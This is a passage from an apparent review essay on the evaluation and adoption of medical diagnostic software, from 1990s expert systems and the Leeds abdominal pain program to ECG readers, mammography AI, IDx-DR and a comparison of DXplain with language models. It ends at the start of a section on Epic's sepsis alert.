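
By the early 1990s several such programs were on sale. In *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (1994), Berner, Webster and colleagues compared DXplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR. Ten expert clinicians summarized 105 difficult cases based on real patients and listed the diagnoses they considered reasonable. The researchers then entered each case into each program, using the vocabulary that the program's developer supplied.

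*Decision Support Systems*, Heathfield's (1995) review of the year's research, reports that the reference standard was a definitive test or an autopsy if available, and otherwise expert consensus. It also reports how many of the correct diagnoses were in each program's knowledge base.

| Measure | Range or average across the four programs |
|---|---|
| Knowledge base contained the correct diagnosis | 73–91% of cases |
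| Program's list contained the correct diagnosis | 52–71% of cases |
| Share of the program's list that the experts considered relevant | 19–37% |
| Share of the experts' list that the program suggested | Less than half |
| Relevant diagnoses that the experts had not thought of | About two per case |

Gaps in the programs' knowledge bases explain some of the missed diagnoses but not all. The most complete knowledge base included the correct disease in 91% of cases, but no program listed the correct disease in more than 71%. The program with that knowledge base must therefore have left out a disease it covered in at least a fifth of the cases. In nine cases none of the four programs listed the correct diagnosis, and three diagnoses were in none of the knowledge bases.

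The experts also considered between about two-thirds and four-fifths of the suggestions on the lists irrelevant. Heathfield worried that these could make the important diagnoses harder to find, or lead inexperienced users to order needless and costly tests. In the same issue, the journal's editor, Jerome Kassirer, gave computer-assisted diagnosis a grade of C.

The two extra diagnoses per case are the best argument for the programs. Their developers said they were meant to remind doctors of possibilities, not to give a final diagnosis. A list of reminders can be useful even if most of it is irrelevant, as long as the reader can tell which items to ignore. Berner and colleagues therefore recommended the programs only for physicians who could do that. Heathfield pointed out that accuracy alone is a poor test of a reminder, and that evaluators would have to measure its effect on the people who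 use it.

No program came first on every measure, so the ranking depended on which measure one cared about. *Relationships Among Performance Scores of Four Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (Berner, Jackson and Algina, 1996) examined how closely seven measures were correlated in the same 105 cases. The measures were whether the program's knowledge base included the disease, whether the program listed the disease at all, whether it listed the disease in the top ten, how relevant, how complete and how long its list was, and whether that list added anything to the experts' list.

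All four programs were more likely to find the correct diagnosis when it was in their knowledge base and when they covered more of the experts' list. Other relationships differed between programs. For example, the link between the length of a program's list and its relevance varied in strength or direction, so a hospital could not assume that a finding about QMR also applied to Iliad.

The length of a program's list of diagnoses was unrelated to whether it contained the right one. This is surprising, since a longer list has more chances to be right. The reason may be that vague symptoms produce long lists and are also hard to diagnose. Berner and colleagues concluded that several measures are needed to describe a program fully.

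### Who enters the findings

All these programs depended on a person to describe the patient in the program's vocabulary. Two doctors may describe the same patient differently, which gives the program different information to work from.

A Canadian study tested QMR on 154 patients from a teaching hospital in Calgary. All had come in with an undiagnosed illness that doctors later identified with objective proof. Two physicians, who knew QMR but were not experts in it, separately entered the information available when each patient was referred. The correct diagnosis was among QMR's top five in 62 cases (40%) for one physician and 56 (36%) for the other.

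A difference of six cases is well within chance, but similar totals do not mean that QMR gave the two physicians the same answers. Because 62 and 56 add up to less than 154, QMR could in principle have succeeded on entirely different patients for each physician. Measuring how much the user matters would require knowing how often the two entries for the same patient led to the same result.

The Calgary results also depended heavily on the definition of success. QMR ranked the correct diagnosis first in 23% of cases, but included it anywhere on its list in 65%. Some lists had more than 150 diseases. In one patient with vague symptoms, the correct diagnosis, an abscess near the ovary, was number 156, further down than any doctor would have read. Coverage was a smaller problem than in 1982. QMR covered the disease in 89% of cases, and excluding the other cases raised the two physicians' rates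 only to 45% and 41%.

The study was also closer to real use than tests on published case records, because the patients came from 1,144 consecutive admissions and the physicians entered only early information. Doctors need help most at that point, before the decisive test results arrive. A program that does well once all the results are in may provide a diagnosis that the doctor no longer needs.

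### DXplain against two language models

DXplain, which the Massachusetts General Hospital's Laboratory of Computer Science created in the 1980s, is still in use and now covers more than 2,680 diseases and 6,100 findings. *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) compared it with the versions of GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 available in early 2024. The researchers work at the laboratory that makes DXplain, and both language models are now several generations old.

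The test used 36 difficult cases based on real patients, apparently the same ones Friedman (1999) used in a trial of physicians working with Iliad and QMR. As far as Feldman and colleagues could tell, nobody had published the cases, so the language models were unlikely to have met them in training. DXplain's developers had not used them either. All 36 diagnoses were in DXplain's knowledge base, so missing diagnoses could not lower its score.

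The researchers gave the language models the text of each case and asked for at least 25 diagnoses in order of likelihood. DXplain could not read the text, so three physicians marked the findings in each case. Two members of the DXplain team, who did not know the diagnoses, then entered the findings that at least two physicians had marked. They did this once with all the findings and once with only those the physicians considered relevant. The researchers ran every version with and without laboratory results, and counted the cases in which the correct diagnosis was among the first 25.

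| System | In top 25, no laboratory results | In top 25, with laboratory results | In top 5, no laboratory results | In top 5, with laboratory results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DXplain, all findings | 20 (56%) | 26 (72%) | 10 (28%) | 14 (39%) |
| DXplain, relevant findings | 18 (50%) | 23 (64%) | 10 (28%) | 14 (39%) |
| GPT-4 | 15 (42%) | 23 (64%) | 7 (19%) | 13 (36%) |
| Gemini 1.5 | 14 (39%) | 21 (58%) | 10 (28%) | 8 (22%) |

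DXplain did better than the language models on most measures, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Adding laboratory results made more difference than switching systems. When all findings were entered, DXplain listed the correct diagnosis in six more cases with the laboratory results than without them, GPT-4 in eight more and Gemini in seven more. But Gemini put the correct diagnosis in its top five less often with the results. A test that supplies complete laboratory data will therefore overstate how well any of these systems would do at a patient's first visit.

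The physicians' markings show why it matters who enters the data. They almost always agreed on what the findings were, but much less on which ones were relevant. In a sample of cases, all three chose the same finding only 20% of the time, and half the findings on the combined list came from just one physician. With laboratory results included, DXplain did better when given all the findings than when given only the selected ones, by 26 cases to 23. Feldman and colleagues suggest connecting such programs directly to medical records, so that nobody has to choose which findings to enter.

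DXplain missed nine diagnoses in every version, for reasons much like those in the 1982 table. One disease's profile left out an abnormal blood protein that can occur with it. Several patients had a rare disease but only vague findings such as fever and anemia, and DXplain ranks common diseases higher when the evidence is weak. It also missed a torn aorta in a patient who had had chest pain for three weeks, because the profile for that condition penalised such a long illness too heavily. DXplain's developers could find and correct the number that set this penalty, but a language model has no such entry to look up.

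How researchers question a language model may also affect its score. Feldman and colleagues cite an earlier report in which GPT-4 put the correct diagnosis in its top six in 61% of the same 36 cases. They consider this close to their own result of 64%, but they counted a correct diagnosis anywhere in the top 25. Their ranking scores imply that it was in the top ten in at most half the cases. Both tests nominally used the same model and cases, so the difference may come from the wording of the request, the version of GPT-4 or the rules for accepting an answer.

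The systems often failed on different cases. DXplain listed the correct diagnosis in 7 of the 12 cases that GPT-4 missed and 9 of the 14 that Gemini missed, and one or both language models listed it in 6 of the 9 that DXplain missed. At least one of the three systems listed the correct diagnosis in 33 of the 36 cases, if success on any version of a case counts. But a doctor who ran a case through all three just once would have up to 75 suggestions to read, and would still have to recognise the right one.

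## Why did most diagnostic programs stay out of routine use?

The main obstacle to routine use of diagnostic programs seems to have been the effort of consulting them. Poor accuracy alone does not explain why doctors left most of them unused. In the 1980s, a British trial of a program for abdominal pain covered more than 16,000 patients. Doctors' diagnoses improved and fewer appendixes burst, yet hospitals never adopted the program on a large scale. Consulting it took several minutes per patient, and doctors usually felt sure of the diagnosis without it. There is less evidence for other explanations, such as the cost of upkeep, fear of lawsuits and professional pride.

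### The Leeds abdominal pain program

F. T. de Dombal and colleagues at the University of Leeds built the program around 1970 for patients whose abdominal pain had begun within the past week. It chose among six specific conditions, such as appendicitis and a perforated ulcer, and a seventh category, non-specific pain, which has no apparent cause and usually settles by itself. Surgeons need to remove an inflamed appendix before it bursts, but an operation for non-specific pain is a mistake.

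The doctor filled in a printed form about the patient's history and examination, and in the early years a research assistant typed the answers into the computer. The program then applied Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating probabilities in the light of evidence. For two candidate diagnoses, the rule is:

odds of appendicitis after the findings = odds before × (frequency of the findings in appendicitis ÷ their frequency in non-specific pain)

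Of the first 304 patients tested, 85 had appendicitis and 149 had non-specific pain, which gives starting odds of 0.57. If a patient's findings are four times as common in appendicitis as in non-specific pain, the odds rise to 2.28, a probability of 70%.

The frequencies came from the records of real patients. Hasman reports in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* that the program did significantly worse when the team used doctors' estimates instead. The team also left out any question that doctors tended to interpret in different ways.

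The 304 patients were emergency admissions to one surgical unit in Leeds in 1971. The program's first choice was right in 91.8% of cases, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor who saw each patient. The doctors did not see the program's answers. In a series of 552 patients the figures were similar, at 91.5% and 81.2%, but the doctors' performance improved during the study. The share of inflamed appendixes that burst before surgery fell from 36% to 4%, then rose back towards its old level after the study closed in August 1972. The study had helped, but the cause could have been the program or the extra attention to each case.

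### The trial in eight centres

*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) tested whether the program would work elsewhere. More than 250 doctors took part at eight centres in England. The trial compared 4,075 patients from before the program was introduced with 12,662 from afterwards. By then the program ran on small computers such as the Apple IIe and drew on data from 6,000 patients in 13 countries.

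| Measure | Before | With the program |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis was correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| First doctor made no diagnosis | 14.0% | 2.0% |
| First doctor missed a condition that needed emergency surgery | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| Team's diagnosis was correct after investigation | 57.9% | 74.2% |
| Inflamed appendix burst before removal | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Operations per year that found nothing needing urgent surgery | 313 | 174 |
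| Patient died | 1.20% | 0.92% |

Chance could easily explain the fall in deaths (p = 0.34). Some of the gain in accuracy came from doctors giving a diagnosis more often, because the scoring counted a missing diagnosis as an error. Among patients who did get a diagnosis, the first doctor's accuracy rose from about 53% to 67%, a gain of 14 points, compared with 20 when missing diagnoses counted as errors. That is still a large improvement, and the fall in burst appendixes does not depend on what the first doctor wrote down. However, the study compared two periods, so other changes at the hospitals may have contributed.

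The program was less accurate than it had been in Leeds. Its most probable diagnosis was right in 68.2% of the 5,739 cases with a known final diagnosis. Doctors skipped the program when they thought the answer was obvious, and including those cases raises the figure to just over 70%. More junior doctors were also collecting the facts.

Moving the program to new hospitals also caused problems. Hasman points out that hospitals with different referral policies see different mixes of disease. Suppose an emergency department sees ten patients with non-specific pain for each one with appendicitis. Findings that meant a 70% chance of appendicitis in the Leeds unit would mean only a 29% chance there, and a program that still used the Leeds odds would suggest far too many operations. Doctors in different places also used the same medical terms differently, which Hasman thought could make the program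 dangerous.

The worst results came from Scotland, where Sutton tested the program on 6,962 cases at three hospitals (*How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, 1989). The program was right in 48 to 59% of cases and an amended version in 56 to 62%, while the doctors were right in 65%. Sutton concluded that such programs had no useful role in diagnosing abdominal pain. Doctors at those hospitals would have had good reason to ignore the program, but inaccuracy cannot explain why hospitals did not adopt a program that seemed to have improved care in the English trial.

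### Computer, form or feedback?

The English trial introduced a printed form along with the computer, and some doctors also received reports on their own performance. To separate the effects of these changes, Adams and colleagues divided 112 doctors at four of the centres into groups. One group used only the form, a second also used the computer, a third used the form and received the reports, and a fourth had all three.

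The paper form alone raised the accuracy of the first diagnosis from 45.7% to 56.7%, probably because it made inexperienced doctors ask all the relevant questions. Adding the computer raised accuracy to 64.8%, so the form alone accounted for more than half of the combined improvement. With all three, every hospital averaged at least 68%.

In the review *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, Sutton (1989) criticised the studies of the program for poor design and selective reporting, and concluded that future work should focus on structured forms and feedback, without the computer. The trial's figures don't support dropping the computer altogether, since it added about eight points to what the form achieved. In *Can computer aided teaching packages improve clinical care*, de Dombal, Dallos and McAdam (1991) compared types of support for inexperienced staff in a study of 12,506 patients at two hospitals.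 Doctors did better with the form and live computer advice than with the form alone, and they did at least as well when a computer-based teaching package replaced the live advice. If teaching doctors in advance works as well as advising them live, a hospital has less reason to make them consult the program about every patient.

### What happened outside the trials

In 1987 seven health districts in north-west England introduced the program. *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (Clyma and Lancaster, 1993) reports that only two still used it routinely after 12 months. Interviews pointed to three main causes: consultants (senior specialists) did not support it, junior doctors were negative about it, and there was too little clerical help. The interviewees included chief executives, consultants and clerical staff, so the account of junior doctors' attitudes may be second-hand.

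Clerical help had also mattered in the eight-centre trial. Doctors who were supposed to use the computer got its advice in about three-quarters of cases, but they ran it themselves in only 44.5%, and a research assistant did the rest. In a later survey, 30.3% of the users who responded said the system took too much time when they were busy. Hasman puts the time at five minutes per patient. At that rate, a doctor who used it for all of the 15 to 20 patients seen in a day would spend 75 to 100 minutes on it.

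Doctors also expected little benefit for the time the programs took. Hasman cites an experiment with software that advised on treating fractures. Before consulting it, trainee doctors were more than 90% confident in their diagnoses and treatment plans, but fewer than 60% of their diagnoses were correct. A doctor who feels that sure sees no reason to spend five minutes checking, though checking would often help.

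A program that covered more conditions might have been useful more often, but the Leeds program's performance fell when developers extended it to indigestion and gynaecological disorders. De Dombal came to believe that a program should deal with a single clinical problem where possible. Such a program is easier to get right, but doctors seldom need it.

### The "Greek Oracle"

*The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (Miller and Masarie, 1990) argued that an overambitious model of diagnostic support had helped to keep diagnostic programs from wide acceptance. In the "Greek Oracle" model, the doctor enters all the facts about a patient and waits for the program to return a diagnosis. INTERNIST-1, from which Miller and Masarie developed the general diagnostic program QMR, had worked this way.

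Miller's later history of the project gives the practical objection to programs designed as oracles. Few doctors lose all their diagnostic ability when they meet a difficult case. They may be stuck on only one point, but they have to enter the whole case, and the program then works through parts they could have solved themselves.

QMR therefore let doctors ask smaller questions. A doctor could ask which diseases make a heart attack more likely, or enter four findings and get a ranked list of diseases that might explain them. Doctors could also have QMR critique their own diagnosis by listing the findings that the diagnosis explained, the expected findings that were absent, and others worth checking next. This divided diagnosis into subtasks and let the doctor decide which ones to use the program for.

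The change was not enough to make QMR a lasting commercial success. Before it went on sale, the team gave free copies to physicians who signed up for three half-days of training at the American College of Physicians' annual meeting. Many physicians expected functions that QMR did not have and had not imagined some that it did. Even very capable physicians could not use it productively after an hour's lecture and demonstration, and had to work through problems of their own beside an experienced user. A company began marketing QMR in the early 1990s, but sales eventually faltered and it is no longer sold. Miller suspects that buyers got too little training. Perhaps, too, few doctors will spend that long learning a tool they rarely need.

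### Isabel in four children's units

Isabel, a web-based program for children's medicine, was a test of what happens when a diagnostic program is quick to consult. Doctors described the patient in their own words, and the program matched the text to written descriptions of diseases. Ramnarayan, Winrow and colleagues made it available to 80 junior doctors at four English hospital units for five months and asked them to use it only when unsure of a diagnosis (*Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice*, 2006).

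| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Children who came with medical problems | 6,903 |
| Attempts to open Isabel | 595 |
| Successful log-ins | 226 |
| Cases in which the doctor entered the patient's details | 177 |
| Cases in which the doctor also completed the second screen, with Isabel's advice | 125 |
| Cases with medical records for experts to review | 104 |

Doctors tried to get advice in 8.6% of assessments, and most of those attempts failed. They complained of missing internet passwords, slow connections and too few computers. The share of attempts that led to an entered case ranged from 14% to 87% across units, so local conditions made a great difference. The study also added to doctors' work by requiring them to type in their own diagnoses and plans before seeing the advice.

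A panel of senior paediatricians decided which diagnoses a safe assessment of each child had to include. The doctors left out at least one of these in 47 of the 104 cases (45.2%) before seeing Isabel's suggestions, and in 34 (32.7%) afterwards. Most of the improvement came from the more junior of the two grades of doctor. In another five cases, Isabel suggested the missing diagnosis but the doctor ignored it.

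The benefit looks smaller by a stricter measure, since Isabel led doctors to add the child's final diagnosis in only three of the 104 cases. On average they considered one more diagnosis per child and ordered 0.2 more tests, none of which was judged harmful in the study. Doctors spent a median of 98 seconds on the advice, not counting the time to type in the case.

The study could not show whether any child fared better. The charity behind Isabel employed the research nurse, and two of the researchers later held shares in the company that sold the program.

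Doctors rated Isabel's usefulness in managing patients at an average of 1.6 out of 5. The ratings correlated only weakly (0.28) with how much the doctors' lists of diagnoses had improved. How helpful a tool seems is a poor guide to how much it helps, which is a problem for any optional tool because doctors rely on that impression when deciding whether to use it again.

### Watson for Oncology

The Leeds program had extensive trials but few lasting users. By contrast, IBM sold Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, to hospitals in several countries in the mid-2010s before any independent trial had shown that it improved patients' care. Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had helped to train it.

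Much of the early research on IBM's Watson for Oncology measured how often the program agreed with doctors. At a hospital in Bengaluru, India, it agreed with a panel of specialists on 93% of 638 breast cancer cases. As in the MYCIN studies, agreement does not prove that the advice was right. A program that nearly always agrees with a hospital's specialists also adds little there. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described unsafe and incorrect recommendations, and that the program's training had relied on small numbers of hypothetical patients. IBM sold much of its health business in 2022.

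Hospitals were evidently willing to buy diagnostic software without good evidence for it, so waiting for better trials is unlikely to be the main reason they did not adopt the Leeds program.

### Cost, liability, resistance and records

The purchase price can't have been the main obstacle for the Leeds program. A computer cost £2,500 to buy and £500 a year to maintain, and some centres paid an assistant about £3,000 a year. If all eight centres had paid for all three, they would have spent £76,000 over two years. Adams and colleagues estimated direct savings of £210,000 over the same period, from fewer operations, fewer tests and shorter stays.

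Upkeep was a greater burden for programs that covered all of internal medicine. Miller explains that research agencies stop paying once a program works and only needs maintenance. After that, the program's home institution must support it or its developers must find paying users. The burden also depends on the subtask, because the known findings of a disease change slowly, while Miller estimates that treatment advice stays current for a few years. A program that lists diagnoses therefore costs less to keep current than one that recommends drugs.

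There is little evidence that fear of lawsuits kept doctors from using diagnostic programs. Clyma and Lancaster did not identify it as a main cause, and Hasman did not mention it. It could still have contributed to the consultants' lack of support.

Professional resistance clearly existed in north-west England, but it was not universal. Of the 76 doctors who answered the survey after the eight-centre trial, only four disapproved of the system on principle, and about 94% thought it should be more widely available. These doctors had worked under committed project leaders, often with an assistant. Districts without such support were much less enthusiastic about the same program, so some of what looks like resistance to computers may have been reluctance to take on extra work.

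A link to patients' records would have removed much of that work. Miller's 1994 review calls it common wisdom that diagnostic programs do best where hospital systems already capture the data. Ramnarayan and colleagues cite a systematic review that found diagnostic programs less effective in practice than software that reminded doctors about preventive care or advised them on prescriptions. They think this is largely because the other software was usually built into the record. But reminding a doctor that a vaccination is due is also much easier than diagnosing an illness, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the link.

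### What language models change

With language models, doctors do not have to translate a patient's story into a fixed vocabulary, and nobody has to write a separate profile for each disease. A doctor can also ask a narrow question and then follow it up, much as Miller and Masarie wanted. Training is less of a barrier because many users already know how to use a chatbot. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026), 65 of the 68 students had used a language model before the experiment. But familiarity with chatbots does not teach people which medical tasks a model does badly.

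Using a language model can still take time. Roemer and colleagues gave the students three written cases. Those with ChatGPT-4o took an average of 505 seconds, compared with 287 for those who used only websites and other ordinary resources. Part of the difference may come from the study's design, since the ChatGPT group first had to solve each case without ChatGPT. But the students had a finished case description to enter. With a real patient, someone has to take the history, examine the patient and write down the results before the model can help.

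Software that reads the medical record or listens to the consultation could reduce the typing, but hospitals would have to connect it to their systems. It would still lack anything nobody had asked about or recorded. The differences between hospitals that caused problems for the Leeds program also remain. A language model has no visible starting odds for a hospital to adjust, so staff would have to test it on their own patients to learn whether it suggests appendicitis too often.

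A better interface does not make a confident doctor ask for a second opinion. A hospital could have the software check every case automatically. This would reach confident doctors who are wrong, but it would also produce warnings about many patients whose doctors are right.

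## What happened when diagnostic software did enter routine use?

Hospitals and clinics adopted diagnostic software for a few tasks, mostly ones that don't require anyone to type in the patient's details. An electrocardiograph prints a suggested interpretation with each tracing. Mammography software works from the X-ray image, and the sepsis alert sold by Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic medical records, works from the record itself. This removed much of the effort that had put doctors off the Leeds program. But software that runs automatically can also spread without helping anyone. American hospitals widely adopted both the mammography software and the sepsis alert before there was good evidence for either, and later studies were disappointing. A retinal screening system and a newer use of AI in mammography did better.

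### Reading electrocardiograms

Computers began interpreting electrocardiograms in the 1950s, when it became possible to convert the tracings into digital form. The program measures the waves in the tracing and suggests findings, such as an irregular rhythm or damage from a heart attack. *The Computerized ECG* (Smulyan, 2018) estimates that computers read more than 100 million electrocardiograms a year in the United States, and says that they save doctors time and read most normal tracings correctly.

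These programs were already in wide use when Willems, Abreulima and colleagues published the first systematic comparison, *The Diagnostic Performance of Computer-programs for the Interpretation of Electrocardiograms* (1991). They gave 1,220 cases to nine programs and eight cardiologists. The reference standard was a diagnosis that doctors had made without the electrocardiogram, so a reading could not score well just by agreeing with other readings.

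| Patient's actual condition | Read correctly by programs (median) | Read correctly by cardiologists (median) |
|---|---|---|
| None of the disorders | 91.3% | 96.0% |
| Thickened left ventricle | 56.6% | 63.9% |
| Thickened right ventricle | 31.8% | 46.6% |
| Heart attack damage, front wall | 77.1% | 84.9% |
| Heart attack damage, lower wall | 58.8% | 71.7% |
| All cases | 69.7% | 76.3% |

The programs trailed the cardiologists by 6.6 percentage points overall, but by less than 5 on healthy people and nearly 15 on people with a thickened right ventricle. Cardiologists also missed more than half of the cases of thickened right ventricle, so the tracing probably contains too little information. The overall figures also depend on the mix of cases. Only 31% of the sample had none of the disorders, and a clinic with mostly normal tracings would see higher overall accuracy from the same program.

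The programs' specificity ranged from 86.3% to 97.1%, and the best came close to the best cardiologists. A hospital therefore could not tell from the median how good its own machine was.

In normal practice, a physician reviews the program's ECG reading and confirms or corrects it. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Sahashi, Chugh and Ouyang, 2025) compared 159,630 automated readings from 2011 to 2023 with the final reports. Physicians had changed 31.3% of the readings. Any change of wording counted, so this is not an error rate. The figures for particular findings are more informative. Physicians deleted 44.6% of the program's statements about heart attack damage to the front wall of the heart and 32.0% of those about the lower wall.

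Deletions show only the errors that physicians noticed. To find the others, someone has to reread the tracings. Lindow, Kron and colleagues did this for 988 primary care patients in southern Sweden whose automated reading mentioned atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter (*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, 2019). Both rhythm disorders raise the risk of stroke, and doctors often treat them with anticoagulants, which prevent clots but can cause bleeding.

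The program was wrong in 7% of its reports of atrial fibrillation and 34% of its reports of flutter. These errors involved 89 patients. The medical records contained the doctor's own reading for 77 of them. The doctors had corrected the error in 41 cases and accepted it in 36. Twelve patients started anticoagulants they did not need, although none had a major bleed on record. In nine cases the doctor had asked a cardiologist, who corrected the reading every time.

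A failure profile would therefore need separate estimates of how often family doctors and cardiologists catch each error. Some of the family doctors may have lacked the skill to see the mistake, and others may have shown automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice against the evidence. Lindow and colleagues suggest that the regional anticoagulation service, which already receives every patient who starts these drugs, should have skilled readers check the tracings. This would put the extra check at the point where a wrong reading leads to harmful treatment. The check would not help patients whose rhythm disorder the program had missed, and the study did not look for such patients.

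### Marking suspicious spots on mammograms

Computer-aided detection marks places on a mammogram that might be cancer so that the radiologist can look at them again. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, began paying extra for it in 2002. Lehman, Wellman and Buist (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, tested the software after it had spread to most American mammography screening. They put its cost at over $400 million a year and wrote that there was little evidence it improved accuracy.

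*Influence of computer-aided detection on performance of screening mammography* (Fenton, Taplin and colleagues, 2007) was the first large study of CAD in ordinary practice. It covered 43 facilities from 1998 to 2002, and seven of them began using CAD during that time. According to NEJM Clinician, the records included 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women. After the seven facilities adopted CAD, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, which means that false alarms rose from 980 to 1,280 for every 10,000 women without cancer. The share of flagged women who had cancer fell from 4.1% to 3.2%. According to Contemporary OB/GYN, biopsies rose by 19.7% while the rate of cancer detection did not change.

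The radiologists may still have been learning to use an early version of the software, so Lehman and colleagues' study of later digital mammograms is a useful second test. The ASCO Post's *Study Finds No Improvement in Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography* reports that the study compared 495,818 mammograms read with CAD to 129,807 read without it. Sensitivity and specificity did not differ. Radiologists using CAD found more cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to a milk duct that may never become dangerous, but they did not find more invasive cancers.

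The study was not randomised, so facilities with CAD may have differed from those without it. Comparing the same radiologists with and without CAD avoids part of this problem. *Computer-aided detection not associated with improved accuracy in digital screening mammography* (England and Jiang, 2015) reports that radiologists who worked both with and without CAD had lower sensitivity when they used it. They may have looked less carefully at areas the software had left unmarked, though the comparison cannot establish the reason.

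Some evidence favored CAD. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* describes a study in which Gromet found that CAD raised the sensitivity of a radiologist reading alone, with only a small increase in the number of women called back. Gromet compared this with readings by two radiologists, which most American practices could not afford. But the much larger 2015 study found no such gain. In *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, a commentary on the 2015 study, Fenton argued that Congress should end the Medicare payments and that society should not invest broadly in new medical technology until large studies have proved its worth in practice.

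### Choosing how many radiologists read a scan

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The MASAI trial tested using AI to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each scan, and to help them detect cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that 53,043 women had AI-supported screening between April 2021 and December 2022, and 52,872 had standard double reading.

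In earlier analyses of the trial, radiologists did 44% less reading work and detected 29% more cancers, according to *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* (Kohli, 2026). If every scan normally gets two readings, a 44% cut leaves an average of 1.12 readings per scan, so roughly one scan in eight still went to two radiologists.

Detecting more cancers is only useful if some of them would otherwise have caused harm. The main result therefore concerned interval cancers, which are found between screenings after a scan that appeared clear. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) showed that AI-supported screening led to no more of these than double reading, within a set margin. HealthDay (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Chance could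 easily produce this difference, which amounts to about 82 cancers against 93, though a press release carried by ecancer presented it as a 12% reduction.

There is stronger evidence that the radiologists missed fewer cancers with AI. epocrates reports a specificity of 98.5% in both groups and a sensitivity of 73.8% with double reading, significantly below the figure with AI. These numbers also allow an estimate of the benefit. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

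double reading: 262 ÷ (262 + 93) ≈ 73.8%

with AI: 338 ÷ (338 + 82) ≈ 80.5%

The 262 is calculated from the reported sensitivity, and the 338 is 29% more than that. On this estimate, AI-supported screening found about 76 more cancers but prevented only about 11, if any, from appearing between screenings. The next round of screening would have found some of the other extra cancers in time, and others might never have made the woman ill. Researchers will need longer follow-up to tell these two groups apart.

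MASAI does not show that the older American software would have worked if radiologists had used it differently, because the Swedish AI was newer and had a different role. The screening programmes were also very different. MASAI's specificity of 98.5% means 1.5 false alarms per 100 healthy women, while the American facilities had about 10 before they adopted CAD.

### Screening for diabetic eye disease without a specialist

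Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Treatment for this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, works best early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations. The IDx-DR system lets a primary care clinic check for retinopathy without an eye specialist. It reports only whether a patient has either swelling of the central retina or retinopathy that is more than mild.

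In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested IDx-DR on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The company that makes it paid for the trial, and Abràmoff was a director and shareholder of the company. As a safeguard, an outside contractor locked the software before the trial began and kept the company from accessing it or the results until the trial ended.

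The clinics' own staff, none of whom had photographed eyes before, operated the system after four hours of training each. They took two photographs of each eye, and the software checked within seconds whether the images were good enough. If not, the operator could try up to three times, then widen the patient's pupils with drops and try up to three times more. The system then gave one of three results: disease detected, disease not detected, or image quality insufficient.

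The reference standard was much more demanding. Certified photographers took images covering more than twice as much of the retina, and three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded them by majority vote. A separate scan measured retinal thickness.

| Measure | Target set beforehand | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |
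| Patients with a usable result | – | 96.1% | 94.6–97.3% |

The sensitivity exceeded its 85% target, but the confidence interval extended below that figure. The formal statistical test used a lower threshold, 75%, and the trial ruled out a sensitivity that low. The system did better on the most urgent cases, detecting 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease.

An almost identical system had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues give several likely reasons for the 10-point drop. The trial's scoring was stricter, because the earlier reference standard was based only on the photographs that the software analyzed and missed any disease outside them. Conditions were also harder, because the clinics' novice photographers took worse images than those used for the reference standard. Recruiting patients for the trial, instead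 of using a ready-made set of images, also reduced bias in the choice of cases.

Abràmoff and colleagues also compare the result with earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly had a sensitivity of 33 to 73%. Those ophthalmologists saw different patients, so this comparison is weaker evidence than MYCIN's blinded one, in which humans took the same test as the program. But many primary care patients would otherwise have had no eye examination, so for them a more relevant comparison is between the software and no examination.

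The system abstained on 33 of the 852 patients with a reference diagnosis because it could not use their images, and ten of those 33 had the disease. How well the arrangement protects patients therefore depends partly on what the clinic does next. If it sends all 33 to an eye specialist, 183 of the 208 people with the disease (88%) reach one, compared with 173 (83%) if it sends them home. Referring all 33 adds only 23 people without the disease to the specialist's patients.

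The system did not flag 13 of 26 patients with signs that can indicate macular degeneration, or 6 of 11 with a possible sign of glaucoma. These diseases were outside the narrow question it was built to answer, but a patient who hears that the test was negative may assume that both eyes are healthy.

The FDA authorised IDx-DR in 2018 for adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with retinopathy. It was the first diagnostic AI system in any field of medicine that the agency allowed to work without a clinician also interpreting the image. Its trial took place before release, in the kind of clinic where the system was meant to be used, so it cannot show whether image quality holds up in everyday work or whether patients keep their specialist appointments.

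### Warning of sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Prompt antibiotics and fluids save lives, so a warning is most useful before doctors recognise the condition. Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. The model recalculates a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes and triggers an alert when the score passes a threshold the hospital sets.

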